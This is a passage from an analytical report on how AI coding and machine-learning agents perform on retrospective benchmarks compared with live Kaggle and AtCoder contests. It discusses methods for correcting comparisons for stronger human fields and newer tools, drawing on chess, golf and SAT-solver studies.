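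In the other comparison, they used only old contests and changed the test data. They took 15 low-complexity MLE-bench contests that still accept late submissions and scored six systems on both MLE-bench's rebuilt test sets and Kaggle's official ones. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the medal counts below.

| Agent | Language model | Medals with rebuilt test data | Medals with Kaggle's test data |
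|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| RD-Agent | o1-preview | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| RD-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| MLE-STAR | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The total fell from 18 medals to 9. The contests' age can't explain this, because the human fields and the agents' tools were the same in both columns.

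The two methods also mostly gave medals in different contests. Three medals were common to both, while 15 appeared only with the rebuilt data and 6 only with Kaggle's. If the methods were equally likely to yield a medal, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, since all six systems faced the same contests and each ran only once. This is modest evidence that rebuilt test sets inflate medal rates, but a good reason not to compare an agent's MLE-bench medal rate directly with its results on Kaggle.

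### Recent contests on Kompete-bench

The second comparison uses Kaggle's scoring throughout. Kulibaba and colleagues added 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, mainly because people and agents in those years had almost the same tools and libraries. Each agent made three attempts per contest, with six hours and one GPU. ML-Master used DeepSeek-R1, and the others used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The middle columns show the average percentage of the field each agent beat.

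| Agent | 15 older contests | 11 recent contests | Recent contests without a valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6 | 14.0 | 4 |
| ML-Master | 41.2 | 10.4 | 3 |
| MLE-STAR | 37.3 | 7.6 | 4 |
| RD-Agent | 35.0 | 6.9 | 5 |
| AIDE | 32.5 | 3.1 | 9 |

None of the agents won a medal in a recent contest. The best result came from KompeteAI, which beat 38% of the field in a contest on detecting personal information in educational data. Averages calculated from the paper's contest-by-contest figures differ slightly for some agents, and AIDE's average in the older contests is clearly lower, at 25.9%, but every agent still shows a large drop.

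Some of the drop comes from programs that didn't work. An agent scored zero if all three of its attempts failed, which happened in 25 of 55 agent-contest pairs for recent contests and 3 of 75 for older ones. Excluding these failures, KompeteAI beat an average of 51% of the field in 14 older contests and 22% in 7 recent ones. Converting each contest's result to the score scale gives a drop of about 0.84 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

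The two groups of contests aren't equally difficult, so this isn't an estimate of g + t₂. Kulibaba and colleagues describe the older contests as mostly straightforward tasks in which an entrant can rank highly without complex modeling. They say the recent ones have large prizes and strong engagement, and that doing well in them takes extensive feature engineering, synthetic data and outside datasets. Prizes probably also attract more determined entrants. The 0.84 therefore includes differences in difficulty and motivation unrelated to the date.

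The older group also extends past the 2014 to 2017 range given in the paper, because it includes the tabular-data contests from December 2021 and May 2022. KompeteAI beat only 29% and 43% of the field in those two contests, both below its average for the group.

KompeteAI also searches research papers and Kaggle write-ups for ideas, though the researchers blocked anything about solutions to the contest at hand. Without the search, its average fell by about 2.5 points in both groups. That loss is proportionally larger from a starting score of 14%, so retrieving published techniques gave the agent no special advantage in the older contests. The techniques that mattered there may already have been in the language model's training data.

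### CoMind in eight running competitions

A second agent from 2025 did much better in current contests than in old ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (*CoMind*, 2025) tested an agent that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and starts from code and discussions posted by other entrants. It won medals in 36% of the 75 MLE-bench contests. They then entered it in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running. The last column of the table applies Kaggle's medal thresholds to the agent's ranks, whether or not the competition awarded medals.

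| Competition | Rank | Teams | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | silver |

In eight current contests, CoMind beat 92.6% of the teams on average and ranked high enough for a medal in every one. In a separate experiment on 20 old, low-complexity contests, it beat 66.8% of the teams, although it had only five hours per contest instead of 24.

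The agent did worse against people with older tools, probably because the two settings differed in other ways. The live ranks come from contests that hadn't finished, and an entry can fall a long way before the end, as one did in the 2019 Santander contest. The benchmark also barred CoMind from using other people's datasets, because a public dataset might contain examples from the rebuilt test sets.

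The shared code matters most for interpreting the live ranks. CoMind improved on the best public notebook in five of the eight competitions, so in the other three it did no better than an entrant who submitted that notebook. The notebook's rank would be a useful baseline, for the same reason AutoGluon's rank is in old contests. In the old contests, CoMind could also read notebooks from before the deadline, so access to them can't by itself explain why it did better live.

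It may, however, help explain why CoMind beat 92.6% of its competitors while KompeteAI beat 14%. Both agents faced people with modern tools, but CoMind could build on the best work posted for the same contest and had four times as much time as KompeteAI, which couldn't see any solutions and was ranked on final leaderboards. Shared code doesn't help every agent. When Li and colleagues gave AIDE a popular notebook to start from, its average in the 20 old contests fell from 51.2% to 46.9%.

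### ALE-Agent on old problems and in live contests

AtCoder provides a cleaner comparison because ALE-Bench uses the original test cases and AtCoder has let an agent compete live. ALE-Agent is the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that Imajuku and colleagues used to test prompts about simulated annealing and beam search. Its full version writes 30 variants of its most promising program at a time, tests each on 50 cases, then continues from the best program it hasn't yet expanded. It generates about 1,000 programs per contest.

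On the ten problems of the lite set, this version averaged an AHC performance of 1,879, which put it in the top 6.8% of AtCoder users. It averaged 2,285 in short contests and 1,474 in long ones.

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 154th (top 16%) in AHC046 and 21st (top 2%) in AHC047. Both were live four-hour contests in 2025, and the agent competed against about 1,000 people in each.

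These ranks aren't directly comparable with the 6.8%, which compares the agent's average with other users' averages. They can be roughly converted to performances, because people reach a performance of 1,600 in about 24% of their contests and 2,000 in about 8.5%. The AHC046 result therefore probably corresponds to a performance between 1,600 and 2,000, which is below the agent's retrospective average for short contests. The AHC047 result probably corresponds to well over 2,000, which is probably above that average.

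So there is no sign that ALE-Agent's percentile fell sharply in live competition, as KompeteAI's did in recent contests. But two contests are too few to rule out a moderate drop. If the agent's results vary as much as o4-mini-high's, the average of two results has a standard error of about 320 points. The benchmark problems are also only a few years old, so a smaller drop was likely anyway.

Sakana AI reports that a newer version of ALE-Agent won a live contest, AHC058, in December 2025, finishing first among 804 participants. Entrants in this contest, which also lasted four hours, planned production by machines that can build other machines. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had thought it would be hard for language models and had expected people to search broadly for a good overall plan, then refine it with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also rebuilt large parts of the plan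 during the annealing, which helped it escape from mediocre plans.

The version that won used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and cost about $1,300 to run, compared with about $100 per problem for the earlier version on ALE-Bench. Its rating from live contests was 2,592, which ranked 66th among active users. The earlier version's rating on old problems was 2,222, in the top 8.6%. The higher live rating reflects better models and a larger budget as well as any difference between old and live contests.

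### The AtCoder world finals

AtCoder also invites each year's best competitors to a final in Tokyo. The 2025 heuristic final had one problem, lasted ten hours and was sponsored by OpenAI, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). An OpenAI model came second. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it ran without human help under the same rules as the finalists. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5% more points than the model, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025).

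The model beat 11 of the 12 people, or 91.7% of the field. That is almost the same as CoMind's 92.6% on Kaggle, but it is a far more impressive result, because a live percentile, like a retrospective one, depends on who entered. One of the 2026 finalists profiled by AtCoder (2026) has a rating of 3,134, more than 500 points above ALE-Agent's in December 2025.

The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days. Contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and could not submit overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers chose a problem meant to favor people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

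OpenAI's system also won the separate algorithm final, in which problems have exact answers. It solved all five problems for 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300.

### Other differences between past and live contests

Harder problems can make the same agent much slower in a live contest than in past ones, even if its rank doesn't drop. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes Borys Minaiev of OpenAI as saying that the company's system usually solved everything in earlier contests in under an hour. In the 2026 algorithm final, it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. Minaiev considered those two significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The human contestants struggled with them too, so the system still came first by a wide margin.

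Organizers may also make problems harder because they expect entrants to use AI. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible. It allowed unrestricted use of AI both in December 2024, before coding agents became popular, and in 2026. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the 2026 problem-setters, explains that the team included far more components than in past years because they trusted entrants to cope with them. An agent that ranked lower in 2026 than in an older ISUCON contest could have faced both a harder problem and people using similar agents.

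Rules on AI vary between contests, so "today's field" means different things in different contests. AtCoder introduced new rules on AI use after ALE-Agent's first live results. In a contest that restricts AI, t₂ covers only ordinary tools and techniques. Where AI is unrestricted, an agent's percentile could fall because its competitors have started using the same language model.

Working time also affects the comparison. In a four-hour contest, a person might revise a program a dozen times, according to Sakana AI, while ALE-Agent produces hundreds or thousands of candidates. People gain more from the extra time in two-week contests, where Sakana AI acknowledged in 2025 that its agent struggled. All three live ALE-Agent results described here come from four-hour contests, so they should be compared with its retrospective results in short contests. On Kaggle, the agents' shorter working time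 probably hurts them most in contests with big prizes, where people work hardest.

Live entrants also get leaderboard feedback, which is often unavailable in retrospective tests. But a live problem is new, so a model can't have learned its solution in training. The contamination checks described earlier covered only older models, so newer ones may have learned the solutions to old problems.

### Which results from 2025 are out of date

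The best agents can now win medals in recent contests. ScienceFlow, for example, won medals in several MLE-bench contests from 2022 or later. Those medals are based on rebuilt test sets, though, and few of the contests are as recent as those in Kompete-bench. The best agents of 2026 also reached about twice CoMind's medal rate on MLE-bench.

On AtCoder, ALE-Agent once placed 21st and OpenAI second, but both have since placed first. Agents' live results may still lag in longer contests, since the 2026 final lasted only two days and some regular contests last two weeks.

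Whether agents keep their lead from past contests when they compete live therefore depends on the platform. On Kaggle, the lead shrank sharply for the agents on Kompete-bench and grew for CoMind, but other conditions also differed in both comparisons. On AtCoder, ALE-Agent's lead stayed roughly the same in spring 2025, and newer agents have since done even better in live contests.

Agents have also scored at or near the top in retrospective comparisons on AtCoder heuristic contests. ALE-Agent's best program for AHC039, which was held before the agent existed, would have placed fifth. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists two systems from 2026 with scores slightly above the human winner's.

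When an agent comes first in both old and live contests, its percentiles are the same, so only its scores can help show whether the old contests were easier for it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports such scores for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. A system based on the model Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 502 on the 2025 problems after that contest had ended, 64 points above the gold-medal threshold. A later version competed during the 2026 contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535, which was 174 points above the threshold and 37 above the best student. However, the developers had adapted the system in between, and the gold threshold fell from 438 to 361, probably because the 2026 problems were harder for people. The larger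 margin therefore can't be attributed to the live setting.

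## Whether human fields have grown stronger, and how to correct for it

When an agent ranks lower in current contests than in old ones, the drop reflects both more skilled competitors and better tools. The field gain, g in the earlier model, includes only the increase in skill, so estimating it requires evidence about the entrants themselves.

### How many people take part

Kaggle registered its millionth user in June 2017 and had 4.2 million users in March 2020 and 13.3 million in May 2023, according to Bönisch and Losaria. But people also register for reasons unrelated to contests. On one day in March 2025, around the time of a Google course on generative AI, 30,701 people signed up.

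Far fewer people compete. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, counted only 197,561 different entrants across 214 medal-eligible Kaggle contests from 2018 to 2025. Contests averaged about 2,100 people, counting every team member, but fields vary a lot, and newer contests don't necessarily have larger ones. The Otto contest had 3,505 teams in 2015, while the eight contests that CoMind entered in 2025 had between 51 and 1,966.

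A field's strength depends more on how many experienced people enter. Kaggle awards lifetime titles, from Expert (two medals) to Grandmaster (five golds, including one won alone). Yao's counts imply the following yearly averages, where an entry means one person taking part in one contest.

| Period | Entries by title holders, per year | Of these, entries by people with a medal from the past year |
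|---|---|---|
| 2018 to September 2022 | 9,400 | 7,800 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 9,900 | 7,300 |

So the number of active, successful competitors stayed about the same while registrations multiplied. This doesn't show that their skill stayed the same, because Kaggle awards medals by rank. The number of medal winners depends on how many contests Kaggle holds and how many teams enter, and wouldn't rise just because everyone improved.

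AtCoder's heuristic contests began only in 2021. Imajuku and colleagues count more than 6,000 users active in the two years before May 2025. There are 10 to 18 contests a year with about 1,000 entrants each, so the average active user entered only about three to six in two years. AHC058 had 804 entrants in December 2025, but one contest is not enough to show that turnout is falling.

### Novices, experts and the middle of the field

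When more people enter a contest, an agent's percentile can rise even while the top of the field gets stronger. Suppose an agent beats every novice and no expert. In an old contest with 200 experts among 400 entrants, it beats 50% of the field. In a current contest with 300 experts among 3,000 entrants, it beats 90%, but its rank falls from 201st to 301st because there are more experts. Those experts may also be better individually.

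In the earlier bell-curve model, a rise from 50% to 90% implies a field gain of −1.28 standard deviations, meaning the field has become much weaker. That correction is right for this agent's percentile but would be badly wrong for an agent competing with the experts. An analyst therefore has to estimate the field gain near each agent's own level instead of using one figure for all agents.

The mix of entrants also affects medals, because the thresholds adjust for the size of a field but not for its share of experts. Chan and colleagues write that the thresholds vary with the number of teams so that a medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every contest. But in the invented field of 400, bronze goes to the top 100, so the agent would have to beat about half the experts. In the field of 3,000, bronze goes to the top 300, so beating one expert would be enough.

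In real fields, title holders are clearly stronger on average, but many finish behind people without a title. In each contest from 2023 to 2025, Yao picked out the 10% of entrants with the highest lifetime titles. They beat about 69% of the field on average, and 32% of them finished in the top tenth, compared with 14% of all entrants.

Professional sports offer better evidence on how the middle and top of a field change. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the best athletes of every era are close to the limit of human ability, while ordinary players gradually catch up. *Bridging Different Eras in Sports* (Berry, Reese and Larkey, 1999) found this pattern in golf. The best players had improved only slightly, but a golfer at the 10th percentile was almost two shots a round better than one at the same percentile fifty years earlier. Batting averages in baseball showed a similar but weaker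 pattern.

If Kaggle's fields had changed as golf's did, old leaderboards would overstate a middling agent's standing more than a top agent's. But anyone can enter most Kaggle contests, while professional golfers have to qualify. If many beginners joined Kaggle, the median could fall even if every regular competitor improved.

### Why ratings can't settle the question

Ratings seem to offer a simple solution, since AtCoder and many other sites rate people continuously. Most of these systems resemble Elo, in which the probability that person A beats person B is

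P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A person rated 1,700 beats one rated 1,500 about 76% of the time. Only the difference matters, so the formula gives the same answer for ratings of 2,700 and 2,500. If everyone improves equally, their results against each other stay the same and so do their ratings.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), also by Yao, makes this point about Codeforces, a site for programming contests with exact answers. For two student contests that have no such ratings, Yao used problems solved or points earned, adjusting each year separately for problem difficulty. That adjustment is sensible for comparing people within a year, but it also removes any improvement of the whole field from one year to the next.

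Ratings can also drift without any change in skill. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) describes a system for another programming site in which people who do better than expected gain more points in total than the others lose, so ratings rise on average unless the designers add a correction. Codeforces also makes corrections, using what *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) calls ad hoc heuristics to curb "rampant inflation". The overall level of ratings therefore depends partly on how well a site's operators choose these corrections.

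Users sometimes suspect the opposite problem, rating deflation. *Rating deflation in 2020 Div. 2* (Jarekczek, 2022) describes a Codeforces user whose rating dropped from 1,741 to 1,597 after returning from four years away. Looking for an explanation, Jarekczek found that the rating of a very regular contestant had apparently fallen by about 150 points in 2020. This is one anecdote, and the regular contestant may have had a bad year, but a change in how a site rates newcomers could cause the same drop in everyone's rating.

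AtCoder changed its heuristic rating formula in 2025 to give less weight to older results and different weights to different contests, according to its *AHC's New Rating System*. A person's rating could therefore change between 2024 and 2025 because of the new formula alone. The change doesn't affect the performance number for a single AHC, but there doesn't seem to be a published study of whether those numbers have drifted since 2021.

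### ALE-Bench's two groups of humans

Whether human fields have grown stronger matters for ALE-Bench because it scores an agent against the original fields but compares its average performance with the averages of people active in 2025. Its rating list contains 6,139 users.

This method assumes that a performance of 1,500 in 2021 represents the same skill as 1,500 in 2025. By the benchmark's own conversions, an average of 1,520 puts an agent in the top 22.3% of users and 1,411 puts it in the top 31.2%. If the field had improved by about 110 points without the scale reflecting it, o4-mini-high's correct place would therefore be nearly nine percentage points lower than reported.

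The method also compares an agent at one moment with people over several years. Suppose a contestant improved steadily from 1,200 to 1,800, with an average of 1,500. An agent as good as this person is now would average 1,800 on the same contests, 300 points above the person's average. People's averages include their early contests, so they understate how good many contestants are now.

Comparing an agent only with regular contestants can have the opposite effect. Imajuku and colleagues focus on users with at least five contests because ratings based on fewer can be far too low. Regular contestants are probably better than people who try one contest and leave, so an agent's percentile may be lower among regulars than in an ordinary field.

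*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares the model o3 with two groups of people separately. It estimates o3's Codeforces rating from its ranks in a set of test contests and compares that rating with those of currently active users. It also compares the share of problems o3 solved with the shares solved by people who entered those same contests. ALE-Bench could likewise report the agent's average percentile among each contest's original entrants beside its percentile among current users. A large difference would show that the choice of comparison group matters, but not which figure is closer to the agent's rank today.

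### Chess moves as an absolute yardstick

The rules of chess don't change, so researchers can check whether ratings drift by using a modern chess program to judge moves from any period against the same standard. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth used the program Rybka 3 to evaluate positions from thousands of games. They defined the error of a move as the value of the position before it minus the value afterwards. They left out the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions in which one side was already far ahead.

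Average error alone can mislead, because complicated games produce more mistakes. The researchers therefore fitted a model that predicts how often a player of a given skill chooses each available move. From the fitted skill they calculated the error they would expect on one standard set of positions, and converted it to a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × expected error

The table compares players who had the same official rating in different periods, using ratings calculated from the moves they chose. An expected error of 0.0572, in units based on the value of a pawn, gives a rating of 2689.

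| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If official ratings had inflated, earlier players would have chosen better moves than later players with the same rating. They chose slightly better moves at 2600 and 2500 but worse moves at 2400 and 2300, so there is no consistent drift. Regan and Haworth had already concluded in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) that there was little or no inflation.

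A field can get stronger even when a given rating still represents the same level of skill. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the world with a rating of 2695. By the time Regan and colleagues wrote, 45 players had reached 2700, and their moves were as good as Karpov's in his prime or better. A player of Karpov's strength would therefore have ranked much lower.

But this yardstick doesn't separate skill from tools. Regan and colleagues consider the objection that Karpov would have played 50 to 100 points better with today's databases, and answer that they are measuring only the quality of the moves, whatever their source. In a later blog post, *should these quantities be linear* (2023), Regan adds that today's players know more about chess than their predecessors and need more computer preparation just to keep up. In the terms used earlier, the improvement in moves is g + t₂, the field gain plus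 people's gain from newer tools.

Regan and Haworth think their method could work for other decisions whose options have well-defined values. It works in chess because the task stays the same, but Kaggle and AtCoder pose new problems in every contest. An experimenter could ask today's contestants to solve an old problem, but many would already know its published solutions.

A program that never changes can serve as a yardstick instead. In the forum thread *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, a user of the chess site noticed that three Maia bots, which imitate human players of different levels, had each lost more than 100 rating points in three years. If the bots played as well as before, players at a given rating must have been stronger than players at that rating three years earlier. The drop could also have come from people learning to exploit the bots' habits.

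The XGBoost results described earlier are a similar test for Kaggle. The library's average percentile was about 11 points lower in the five newer contests than in the five older ones. Stronger fields could explain the drop, but so could harder problems, so it is only weak evidence that Kaggle's fields improved.

### Following people who competed in both periods

Another approach uses shared entrants, people who competed in both an older and a newer contest. Berry and colleagues used it to compare athletes who never competed against each other. Mickey Mantle and Mark McGwire, for example, never played baseball in the same season, but both of their careers overlapped with Reggie Jackson's. Thousands of such overlaps connect players across the twentieth century.

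For golf, they modeled a player's expected score in a round as

expected score = θᵢ + δ_year + γ_round + fᵢ(age)

Here θᵢ is player i's average score at peak ability, and δ_year is the year's difficulty, including the effect of its equipment. γ_round adjusts for an unusually hard or easy round, and fᵢ(age) is the number of shots the player loses by being younger or older than the peak age. Berry and colleagues estimated all four at once from 488 golfers' scores in major tournaments.

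The study separated the effect of better equipment from that of better players. It found that the Masters tournament had become about one shot a round easier since the mid-1950s for a golfer of constant ability, and attributed this to equipment. Weaker players had also improved by almost two shots on top of that.

This separation is possible in golf because the Masters is played on the same course every year. If returning golfers of constant ability take fewer shots than before, conditions or equipment must have improved. On Kaggle, the data and scoring change with every contest, so only ranks can be compared across contests.

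Suppose a group of returning Kaggle entrants beat 60% of the field in an old contest and 45% in a recent one. In the bell-curve model, those percentiles correspond to scores of 0.25 and −0.13. If the group's skill hasn't changed, the field has gained 0.38 standard deviations. An agent that beat 80% of the old field has a score of 0.84, and subtracting 0.38 leaves 0.46, or the 68th percentile of the recent field.

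How much the field improved depends on how the returning entrants changed in the meantime. If they improved by 0.2 and still fell behind, the field must have gained 0.58. If they got worse by 0.2, perhaps because they had less time to compete, their own decline explains part of their fall, and the field gained only 0.18.

| Change in returning entrants' skill | Field gain | Agent's corrected percentile |
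|---|---|---|
| 0.2 worse | 0.18 | 75 |
| unchanged | 0.38 | 68 |
| 0.2 better | 0.58 | 60 |

None of these corrections removes the effect of the agent's newer tools. Let s be a returning entrant's standing in the old field, p the entrant's personal improvement, and t the gain from newer tools. In the recent contest, the entrant has improved by p + t, but the field's average has risen by g + t. The entrant's new standing is therefore s + p − g, because t cancels. If newer tools are worth another 0.5, the agent in the middle row would rank at about the 49th percentile among today's entrants, instead of the 68th. Estimating t requires a separate experiment with matched tools.

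When the same agent enters both contests, its drop measures g + t₂, while the drop of returning people with unchanged skill measures g. If the agent fell by 0.8 and the people by 0.38, then t₂, today's entrants' gain from newer tools, is about 0.42. Both drops should come from the same pairs of contests, since otherwise a difference between the problems could be mistaken for a gain from tools.

### When newer tools help some people more

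Berry and colleagues assume that the effects in their model add up, so a player who would beat another today would also have beaten the same opponent fifty years ago, at the same stage of their careers. This is doubtful on Kaggle, where CatBoost helped entrants who didn't know how to encode categories far more than those who did. Returning experts could therefore do worse against beginners who have only installed a better library, and the calculation would count part of the gain from better tools as a stronger field.

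Teammates cause a related problem. The hockey player Bernie Nicholls scored 78 points one season and 150 the next, after Wayne Gretzky became his teammate. Berry and colleagues think such effects are one reason their model fits hockey less well than golf. A returning Kaggle entrant could rise in the same way by joining a stronger team. Yao reports that people entered alone in 73% of cases, so an analyst could restrict the comparison to them and still have plenty of data.

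Kaggle's public archive contains what a shared-entrant study needs, including dates, team members and final ranks. In Yao's data, people who competed both before and after the release of ChatGPT account for 124,327 of the 444,698 entries, or 28%. But Yao studied how well medals predict later results and compared people only within each contest, so the analysis doesn't estimate whether later fields were stronger.

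### Who returns and who drops out

Competitors who return aren't typical of the original field. Yao grouped everyone who competed between 2018 and September 2022 by the number of medals they had won, then checked who competed again from 2023 to 2025.

| Medals | Share who returned |
|---|---|
| none | 7.8% |
| 1–2 | 24.6% |
| 3–5 | 39.3% |
| 6 or more | 56.6% |

If an old field had 1,000 people without medals and 100 with six or more, then at these rates 78 of the first group and about 57 of the second would return. The second group would make up 9% of the old field but 42% of the returning entrants. The returning entrants' results would therefore mainly show how competition changed near the top, and an agent at the median might need a very different correction.

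An analyst could partly fix this by giving more weight to returning entrants without medals, so that the group matches the original field. But the few beginners who return are probably more committed than those who quit, and perhaps improved more. If people who fall behind tend to leave, the remaining entrants will appear to hold their rank, and the analyst will underestimate how much the field has improved.

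In Yao's full sample, medals from contests in which people uploaded predictions became a much weaker guide to later results after 2022. A study limited to people who competed in both periods would have found a decline only about a third as large. Dropout doesn't explain the whole difference, because the full sample also includes newcomers.

Berry and colleagues also had incomplete records. They included only golfers who had played in at least ten major tournaments, and couldn't find birth dates for about a quarter of those born before 1940, mostly lesser-known players. Including the missing players would have lowered the estimated level of the early fields, so weaker golfers may have improved even more than the results suggest.

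### Separating personal improvement from field gain

Even without dropout, returning entrants' ranks can't show whether the field has improved, because the entrants may have improved at the same steady rate. If both improve by 0.1 standard deviations a year, the returning entrants keep the same percentile, just as they would if neither improved. A larger sample doesn't help, because everyone who returns a year later has also had another year to learn.

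The analyst needs an assumption about how people improve. The sports model uses an average age curve for each sport, with the same peak age for everyone in it. The golf curve is nearly flat around its peak. An average golfer aged 25 to 40 plays within a quarter of a shot of his best, so golfers in that range are useful for comparing fields from different years. For Kaggle, the equivalent might be people who have competed regularly for five years or more, if their skill has leveled off by then. But they may have less time for contests than before, and a rank doesn't show how much effort went into it.

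Luck in the first contest adds another error. Suppose an analyst chooses people because they did well in one old contest, and half of their lead of 0.25 standard deviations over the average came from luck. We would expect them to fall from the 60th to the 55th percentile in the next contest even if nobody's skill had changed. Using each person's average over several old contests reduces this error.

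Linking 2015 to 2016, then 2016 to 2017 and so on, should work better than comparing the few people who entered in both 2015 and 2025, because individuals have less time to change between contests. In Yao's results for contests before late 2022, someone with one medal from the past year finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than someone with none, while a medal more than a year old added only one or two points. Old success is a poor predictor of current performance, whether because skill or effort faded or because the tools and tasks changed.

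Errors accumulate across a chain of short links, though. If each yearly estimate has an independent random error of 0.05, the total after ten years has an error of about 0.16. A bias is worse because it doesn't average out. If personal improvement hides 0.05 of field gain every year, the ten-year estimate is too low by 0.5. Correcting this would move an agent from the 80th percentile to the 63rd.

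Berry and colleagues checked their model by using data up to 1996 to predict the 1997 seasons of ten leading hockey players, and most of the predictions were close. A Kaggle study could do the same by predicting where known entrants would finish in later contests. Good predictions would show that the model tracks relative skill, but they couldn't rule out that the returning entrants and the field had improved equally.

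### A fixed correction per year

Psychologists have a simpler correction for old IQ tests. A test's norms are the results from a sample of people, and they define an average score. During much of the twentieth century, average performance in many countries rose by about three IQ points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Someone tested against norms that are 20 years old may therefore score about six points too high, and some psychologists subtract 0.3 points for each year since the test's publisher collected the norms. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so this correction is 0.02 standard deviations a year.

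Researchers can estimate the yearly rate at which test scores rise by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, each with norms from a sample chosen to represent the population. The rate isn't constant, and in some countries scores have stopped rising or have fallen. Kaggle's fields consist of whoever chose to enter, and the mix changes with the prize, the subject and the number of beginners. A fixed yearly correction could therefore be too large for one contest and go in the wrong direction for another from the same year.

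## Re-running old contests with matched tools

Measuring an agent's advantage from newer tools requires an experiment that changes only the tools. No one seems to have run a complete one on an old Kaggle contest, but three computer scientists ran one on a different kind of program, and most of their design would also work for a Kaggle contest.

### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

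A SAT solver searches for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Solvers and computers both improved greatly in the two decades before 2019. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the two kinds of progress by running three older and three newer solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per formula, and the table shows how many of the 200 formulas it solved.

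| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the older solvers | | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the newer solvers | | 94 | 191 |

This crossed design tests every combination of old and new solvers and computers. Testing only old solvers on the old computer and new solvers on the new one would have shown a gain of 138 formulas, but not its cause. The new computer alone adds 27 formulas and the new solvers alone add 41. The other 70 of the 138 appear only when both are new.

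The new computer therefore let an old solver solve 27 more formulas and a new one 97 more. The difference remains after converting the shares solved to bell-curve scores, as with percentiles, where the new computer adds about 0.4 for the old solvers and 1.8 for the new ones. Likewise, an evaluator who takes away only an agent's newer libraries could measure a different gain from one who also takes away its newer graphics processor.

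The solvers' ranking also changed with the computer. MapleSat19, which won the main SAT competition of 2019, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three newer solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that its developers tuned it closely to modern hardware. The ranking of agents might change in the same way if some depend more than others on recent libraries.

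The experiment only partly recreated the conditions of 1999. Old operating systems were unobtainable or wouldn't run on the new machine, so all the tests used modern operating systems and compilers. The formulas came from collections that included competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often used this set to tune solvers. That may have helped the newer solvers, much as published solutions to an old contest can help an agent.

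Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. New solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. But both combinations reach 124 when counting every formula solved by at least one of the three solvers in each group.

### The same design for a Kaggle contest

A Kaggle version varies who does the work and which tools they have. The table gives the four scores on the old field's scale. Here g is the field gain, t₁ is the agent's tool gain, t₂ is the tool gain of today's entrants, and a is the agent's standing among today's entrants when everyone has the old tools.

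| | Tools of the contest's date | Today's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Today's entrants | g | g + t₂ |
| Agent | a + g | a + g + t₁ |

An ordinary retrospective placement measures only the agent's score with today's tools. An analyst who had scores for both the agent and the people, with both the old tools and today's, could calculate the differences by subtraction. Today's tools change the agent's score by t₁ and the people's by t₂. If the agent leads the people by a with the old tools, its lead with today's tools is a + t₁ − t₂, which is its standing in today's field.

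In the SAT results, the newer solvers gained far more from the newer computer than the older solvers did, so t₁ and t₂ may not be equal. Only an experiment that tests both agents and people can show whether agents gain far more from newer tools than people do.

### An agent with only period software

An evaluator can estimate t₁ by running the same agent twice on one old contest, once with period software and once with today's:

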